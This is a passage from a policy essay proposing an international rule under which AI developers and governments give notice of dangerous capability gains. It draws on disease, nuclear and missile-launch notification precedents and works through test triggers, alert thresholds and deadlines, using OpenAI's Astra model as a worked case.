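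Voluntary notices can stop when one side feels it is giving more than it gets. The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*, from 2010, reports that Russia had provided launch notices for years but stopped two years earlier, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. The United States then promised notice of commercial and NASA space launches and of "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, which left room to keep some secret. A diplomat expected Russia to resume its notices.

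### Where the comparison with AI holds and breaks

Drafters of an AI notification rule, like drafters of disease rules, know some of the dangers in advance but not all of them. The people who first learn of an event often don't work for the government. The nuclear convention deals with the same problem by making each state responsible for notifying accidents at private facilities under its jurisdiction. Large training runs and releases are planned, like missile tests, so developers could give notice beforehand.

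States have less incentive to notify others about AI, however. Under the older treaties, other states can often discover the event for themselves, and the state that gives notice usually gets something in return.

| Event | Can other states detect it without a notice? | What silence may protect | What a notice may bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | Often, through infected travellers or unofficial reports | Travel and trade | Help with the response |
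| Nuclear accident with fallout abroad | Yes, with radiation monitors | The reputation of the government and its nuclear industry | Help, and less anger from neighbours |
| Long-range missile test | Yes, if they have early-warning radar or satellites | Details of the test | Less risk that a rival mistakes it for an attack |
| AI capability gain | Often not, until someone uses or releases the model | A lead over rivals | Little, unless others promise notices or help in return |

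A capability gain may leave no trace outside the developer's computers. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, no foreign instrument could have detected the change. The developer's own government may not know either. Health officials already struggle to get information from other ministries, and an AI official would have to get it from a company with secrets to protect. A capability gain is also harder to date than an explosion or a launch, so a duty to give notice "forthwith" would have no clear starting point.

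The greatest difference is that a state may welcome a gain in AI capability and want to keep it, whereas no government wants an epidemic or a reactor fire. Once news of an epidemic or fire is out, a government's interests largely match those of its neighbours. A detailed notice about an AI system could also help rivals catch up, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment of its research. Missile notices avoid most of this problem because they reveal where and when a missile will fly but little about how to build one. An AI notice that named only the type of ability would also reveal less, but other states would find it harder to judge how worried to be.

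## Writing an international notification rule for AI capability gains

### Existing plans and proposals

The closest thing to an international notification rule for AI is a plan by the United States and China to warn each other about serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" to China's vice premier in September 2026 (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). Days later, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a direct channel (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). The presidents' summit still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

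Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that U.S. and Chinese negotiators discussed notices for incidents that reach the level of a national security risk. By 17 November, neither government had made clear what that level is, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

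The plan also covers incidents rather than capabilities. On a natural reading, China would be told if an American model had broken into a power grid, but not if a model was merely capable of doing so. Treasury Secretary Bessent's November speech came a little closer to addressing capabilities. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. Officials who share test methods could later agree on which results are worrying.

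Researchers have proposed some of the procedures a notification rule would need. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that each developer and a government agency name a contact point, with 24-hour emergency phone lines like those of the US nuclear regulator. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a single AI project under US government leadership, proposes routine reports on fixed dates or whenever effective compute has risen by a set amount. Capabilities that emerged without warning would be reported through a faster channel, modelled on the CRITIC system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to top officials, including the president.

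Both schemes are national. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) addresses the international problem and cites the nuclear notification convention, the health regulations, the rules for investigating air accidents and the Basel II banking standards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that China, the European Union and the United States are converging on similar tools, such as capability-based risk assessment and fast incident reports. This convergence is encouraging, though governments with similar tools may still set very different thresholds.

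Other campaigners want prohibitions. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, would cap the computing power developers may use in training. A ban and a duty to notify need many of the same definitions, but the threshold for notification can be lower because a false alarm doesn't force anyone to stop work.

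Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid "a race to the bottom". Without shared standards, states would find it hard to interpret each other's notices, although Anthropic's policy does not propose that states notify one another.

OpenAI has made more specific proposals. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), called for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. Twelve days later, the company's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Curi reports that OpenAI wants national AI safety institutes to help set the standards, and wants to include incidents during testing as well as in the real world. Developers currently lack a common standard even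 for incidents, and Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying it was "past time" to define when and how they share cases of misalignment.

In November, Pachocki proposed "common limits", under which developers would agree not to pass a certain level of pretraining loss, combined with other measurements, until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, argues more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not specified the first cutoff or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

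OpenAI's limits would determine when developers must stop, not when they must notify anyone. But developers would need a common measure to apply a shared limit, and a notification rule could use the same measure.

### What to measure

Loss is an attractive measure because it is a single number that developers already record. However, companies calculate it per token and split text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's loss look lower.

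Suppose two models predict a 40,000-character passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 9,000. One model splits the passage into 10,000 tokens, so its loss is 0.90 per token. The other splits it into 13,000, so its loss is 0.69. A limit of 0.70 per token would bind only the developer whose model uses shorter tokens. Both models have a penalty of 0.225 per character, so a per-character limit would treat them the same.

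OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment is easy. Mowshowitz notes that training data also affect the scores, but thinks it would be fine at first to compare only models from the same family. That would be enough for a relative trigger, which compares a developer's model with one of its earlier models.

Gains after pretraining are a more serious problem. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

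If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, falling loss would account for only 48% of progress. By the time loss alone showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, the models would have improved as much as an 18-fold gain would normally imply, since 4^(1/0.48) is about 18. Ivanov's interval gives a range of 8× to 256×, and even the low end is twice what a drafter would expect from a 4× rule. However, Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily applies to closed models.

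A notification rule should therefore use compute and loss only to decide when to test, and use the results of tests in particular fields, such as biology and cybersecurity, to decide when to notify.

### Where to draw the lines

The agreement should define the dangerous level in each field itself, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reworded theirs.

Tests go out of date much faster than definitions, as happened with Google's hacking challenges. The main text of the agreement could therefore describe each danger in words, while an annex listed the current tests and pass marks. A technical committee could revise the annex twice a year. Whenever it changed a pass mark, developers would report their next result against both the old and new marks, so that the change alone could not cancel an alert.

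The annex would set an alert mark below each line. OpenAI had no such mark when it assessed Astra. Governments would need to know the marks, but Google usually keeps its own private. Developers would need to count partial successes as well as complete ones.

The rule also needs a relative trigger for dangers its drafters have not thought of. Basing this trigger on a forecast has advantages over basing it on a multiple of effective compute. Before each round of tests, the developer would write down the range in which it expected 80% of its results to fall. A result above that range would count as an unexpected gain, whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better tools.

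A developer could defeat this by forecasting very wide ranges. Officials could detect that over time, because about one result in five should fall outside an honest 80% range. With honest ranges, the chance that 20 independent results in a row would all fall inside is only about 1%.

The rule should set a maximum time between tests, such as three months, in case every other trigger fails. The rule could require full tests only for a developer's most capable model, to avoid the hurried tests that Anthropic blamed on its own three-month cycle.

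### Proof, deadlines and the notice itself

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards to models before they had proof of danger, and a notification rule should likewise require notice before there is proof. Every notice should state whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or the developer just cannot rule that out, and give a date for reviewing any unresolved finding.

A rule that uses the phrase "cannot rule out" needs to specify a probability, because nobody can rule out a crossing completely. In the earlier invented example, a missed crossing did 1,000 units of harm. If a mistaken confidential notice to several governments did 50 units, notice would be justified when the probability of a crossing was above 50/1,050, or about 5%. Governments might choose a different figure, but any figure would oblige developers to state a probability.

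The deadline should start from a recorded event, such as the end of a test. The simplest safeguard against delay after that is to have the finding default to "not ruled out", which would trigger notification, if the developer has not shown within 30 days of an alert that a crossing is unlikely.

Most notices should go first to the developer's own government, which can ask questions and compel answers. Lehane wants developers to notify organisations whose systems their models have broken into. Those incidents have identifiable victims, but a model that could design a pathogen could endanger any country, so the government would have to notify every member state.

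Each state would also need someone to receive the notice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries partly on whether their computer emergency teams belong to an international network and whether they have signed an information-sharing agreement that explicitly covers AI. Those teams already receive urgent warnings about software flaws, so they could handle a notice about cyber capabilities. A notice about biological capabilities would have to reach health and security officials too.

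As for content, *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026) proposes a "Frontier Capability Registry". It would record which systems had crossed significant thresholds, the evaluations behind each classification, the tools and environments those systems could use, and the safeguards they required. That is a good basis for a confidential report to the home government. A notice to foreign states should be shorter:

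- the field, the level and whether the model has crossed it or the developer cannot rule that out;
- the kind of evidence, without test answers or attack details;
- whether the weights are secure and whether the developer plans a release;
- the next review date and an official to contact.

It would leave out training methods, the amount of compute and where the developer keeps the weights.

### An illustrative rule

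The rule below illustrates how these choices might fit together. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are debatable. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California and New York use.

| Stage | What starts it | What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Effective compute reaches 4× that of the last fully tested model, or three months have passed since the last full test | The developer tests its most capable model, released or not, and sends the results to its own government | 30 days |
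| Alert | A result reaches an alert mark or exceeds the developer's forecast range | The developer notifies its own government in confidence | 72 hours after the result |
| Crossing | The model has crossed a line, or the chance that it has is at least 5% | The developer tells its government, which notifies the other member states in confidence | 72 hours for the developer, then 24 hours for the government |

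If a developer skips a required test, its government treats the result as "not ruled out" and notifies the other states. After an unexpected gain, the next full test is due in six weeks instead of three months. Every quarter, each government sends the others a short return confirming that its developers have completed their tests and listing any open notices. It sends the return even if it has nothing to report, so the others will notice if one is missing.

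### Astra under this rule

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out having crossed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If the agreed line had matched that threshold, OpenAI would have had until 9 August to tell the US government, which would have had until 10 August to tell other states.

OpenAI announced its doubts publicly on 7 August, so a notice on the last permitted day would have reached foreign governments after the news did. It could still have given them a contact and a review date, but little extra warning. The rule would have been much more useful if OpenAI had said nothing until the release on 3 September, because other states would then have had 24 days' notice.

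A rule that required proof before notification would have failed in that case. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, so under the same deadlines foreign governments might not have heard until 5 September, two days after the release.

The alert stage could have helped earlier, depending on where the mark was set. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% of a large set of hacking challenges and Astra solved 38%. If officials had used that set with an alert at 10%, Sol would have triggered a confidential notice to the US government before Astra became an issue. With an alert at 25%, Astra would have been the first model to reach it. Even the right kind of alert can come too late if the mark is too high or if developers test only finished models.

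### A large jump far from any line

Suppose a developer finds a much better method of reinforcement learning, and its latest model succeeds in 5% of attempts on a cyber test, up from 1%. The alert threshold is 22% and the dangerous level is 50%. On the same invented curve, in which each fourfold rise in effective compute multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, this improvement is equivalent to a tenfold rise in effective compute.

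Pretraining loss has not changed, so a 4× trigger based on loss would miss the jump, but the quarterly test detects it. The success rate is above the 1% to 3% the developer had expected, so the developer must notify its own government within 72 hours and test again in six weeks, but other states receive no special notice.

That seems right for a model that fails 95% of the time. But another jump of the same size would raise its success rate to about 22%, right at the alert threshold, and a third jump would take it past the dangerous level. The home government would have time to prepare, but other states would not know they needed to.

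States that wanted warning of unexpected gains as well as dangerous ones could add a line to the quarterly return. The line would give the number of results in each field that exceeded forecasts, without naming developers or publishing scores. This would show that something had changed without revealing how to copy it. If a country had only one or two frontier developers, however, other states could easily guess which company was responsible.

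### How many notices a multiple would produce

A simpler rule would require a notice to all member states whenever a developer's effective compute rose by a fixed multiple. If effective compute grows G-fold a year and the multiple is M, the number of notices from n developers is:

n × ln G / ln M

This is the reciprocal of the earlier interval formula, multiplied by the number of developers. The table assumes six developers growing at the same steady rate.

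| Growth in effective compute per year | Notices a year at 2× | At 4× | At 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 19 | 10 | 7 |
| 35× | 31 | 15 | 12 |
| 81× | 38 | 19 | 15 |

Even 38 notices a year would not overwhelm a government office, so the number is not the main problem.

The main problem is that most of these notices would reveal little about danger. Under a 2× rule, a developer with steady growth of 9× a year would send one every 3.8 months, whether its models were harmless or close to being dangerous. Recipients could predict the dates. A larger multiple would mean fewer notices, but it wouldn't make them more informative and would allow more growth between them. Under a 6× rule, a model could improve 5.9× without the developer having to send a notice.

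The dates of the notices would also reveal the developer's rate of progress, which is sensitive. A rival that received a notice of a doubling once every 3.8 months could work out that the developer's effective compute was growing about 9× a year. If the notices started arriving twice as often, the rival would know that the developer had found a way to speed up.

A multiple suits a duty to test much better, because it only has to set a reasonable time for testing, and the test then shows whether the gain matters. In the illustrative rule, the multiple would matter mainly during a large training run, since with steady growth the three-month limit would trigger a test first.

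The layered rule might produce as many foreign notices as a rule based on a multiple. If each of the six developers crossed one new line in each of three fields every two years, there would be nine real crossings a year. Precaution would add false alarms. When Edelstein and colleagues applied the four health questions strictly, they got 80 unnecessary notifications for 44 necessary ones. At that ratio, member states would receive about 25 notices a year, more than under a 4× rule with growth of 81×. But each notice would include the field and the level of danger, so officials could decide which agency needed to act.

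If several developers reached the same threshold within a few months, the later notices would be less surprising. States would still need them, because each developer adds another set of model weights that someone could steal and another company whose safeguards might fail.

### Comparing developers and catching evasion

*GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* raises an objection to any rule that relies on company ratings. OpenAI both set the Critical threshold and assessed Astra against it, and outsiders cannot tell whether another company's highest tier means the same thing. A rival's model may already have reached the same level of capability under a different label.

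Shared definitions would solve part of this problem. They look achievable in biology, because OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons both concern help for people with limited training. Thresholds for AI research differ much more, so governments could start with an agreement that sets notification rules for biology and cybersecurity, and has them exchange forecasts on AI research until they have a better measure.

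Even with the same definition and test, developers may get different scores because they use different tools or numbers of attempts. Officials could check for this by having every developer test the same older model, chosen so that all of them could run it. If it scored 20% at one company and 30% at another, the gap would come from the companies' methods. Officials could then investigate the gap before comparing newer models.

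Developers might also try to avoid a trigger. Splitting a large gain into small ones would not work, because the rule compares each model with the last fully tested one, but a developer could manipulate the measure. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that a developer could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agrees that a developer could sabotage its score on a known dataset. Keeping the test texts secret would make sabotage harder, and the quarterly test would still be due if the sabotage succeeded.

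The simplest way for a company to evade notification is to skip testing. If it never tests whether its model can help with pathogens, it will never find a reason to report the model. Under most present laws, it faces few consequences for not knowing. Under the illustrative rule, a missing test would lead to the same notice as an inconclusive one, so the company would gain nothing by skipping it.

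Weak testing is harder to prevent, because a developer can run every required test but make little effort to draw out the model's full ability. Government testers could repeat a sample of the tests with their own methods. Reducing the penalty for honesty would also help. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a notification agreement could apply the same principle to capabilities. These measures would not stop a developer determined to deceive its own government, but they would make deception riskier.

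### Races and theft

A notice could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If a government learns that a rival's company has a model able to break into hardened systems, it may tell its own developers to hurry, and it may also try to steal the model's weights. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes fierce competition between the two countries and accusations of AI theft. President Trump agreed to the alert channel but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

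Secrecy does not remove these risks. Governments that know little may assume the worst, and spies may learn about a model anyway. Some developers also choose to reveal a lot. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day, and Pachocki published the company's loss record while acknowledging that it showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. For a company this open, a short confidential notice would add little risk.

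The objection is much stronger for a secret model, because a notice could be how a rival first learns that a valuable target exists. The agreement could let a government delay the notice for a few days while the developer moves the weights to a more secure system. The delay would need a fixed limit, perhaps seven days, because a government could otherwise keep postponing any notice on the grounds that security work was unfinished. The government would also have to record its reason for the delay.

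In its recommendations on security for automated research, Anthropic says that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Members of a new notification agreement could not assume this, and would have to protect their weights from one another for years while exchanging warnings, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile launches.

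Two countries with similar capabilities would have a reason to exchange notices, since each would learn about the other's dangerous models. A country without a frontier developer would have no comparable secrets to offer, but it could still help a country that notified it by fixing vulnerable software quickly or watching for misuse. If the strongest countries accepted only secrets in return, they would probably notify only one another.

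### Verification and what governments know

Under the illustrative rule, even if two governments never agreed on whether a developer's effective compute had reached 4×, their dispute would change only the date of a test, by three months at most. It could not cancel a notice to other states, because no such notice depends on an effective-compute multiple.

Test results are also hard to verify from abroad. A foreign government could not demand access to a secret model without creating the risk of theft that the notifying state fears. False notices would probably be rare, since few states would want to attract attention by inventing a dangerous model. The greater risk is that states would not report real ones. WHO's power to act on unofficial reports is a useful precedent. If a researcher, journalist or intelligence service suggested that a developer had crossed a line, another member could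 ask the developer's government for a reply within 24 hours. A denial would not prove much, but a false one could damage the government's credibility when the model became public.

Members could practise the procedure before they need it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests emergency drills for the discovery of a dangerous capability. In an international drill, one government might send a notice outside office hours about a fictional model. The others would try to reach the right officials, ask for missing facts and decide what to do. This would test the phone numbers and the wording of the notice without exposing anyone's secrets.

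The weakest point of a notification rule may be the home government's knowledge, because a state cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. AI companies' reporting to the US federal government is currently voluntary. States can answer for private nuclear reactors because these usually have a licence and a regulator, but in most countries AI developers have neither.

Each member would therefore need a domestic law that required its developers to run the tests, report the results and keep a contact available at all hours. Lehane says OpenAI supports federal requirements for testing and incident reporting, and a law on capability reports could build on those requirements. States could start exchanging quarterly returns before every member had passed such a law, provided each state specified in its return whether reporting was mandatory there. Recipients would know whether "nothing to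 report" meant that developers had tested their models and found no danger, or only that no company had volunteered information.
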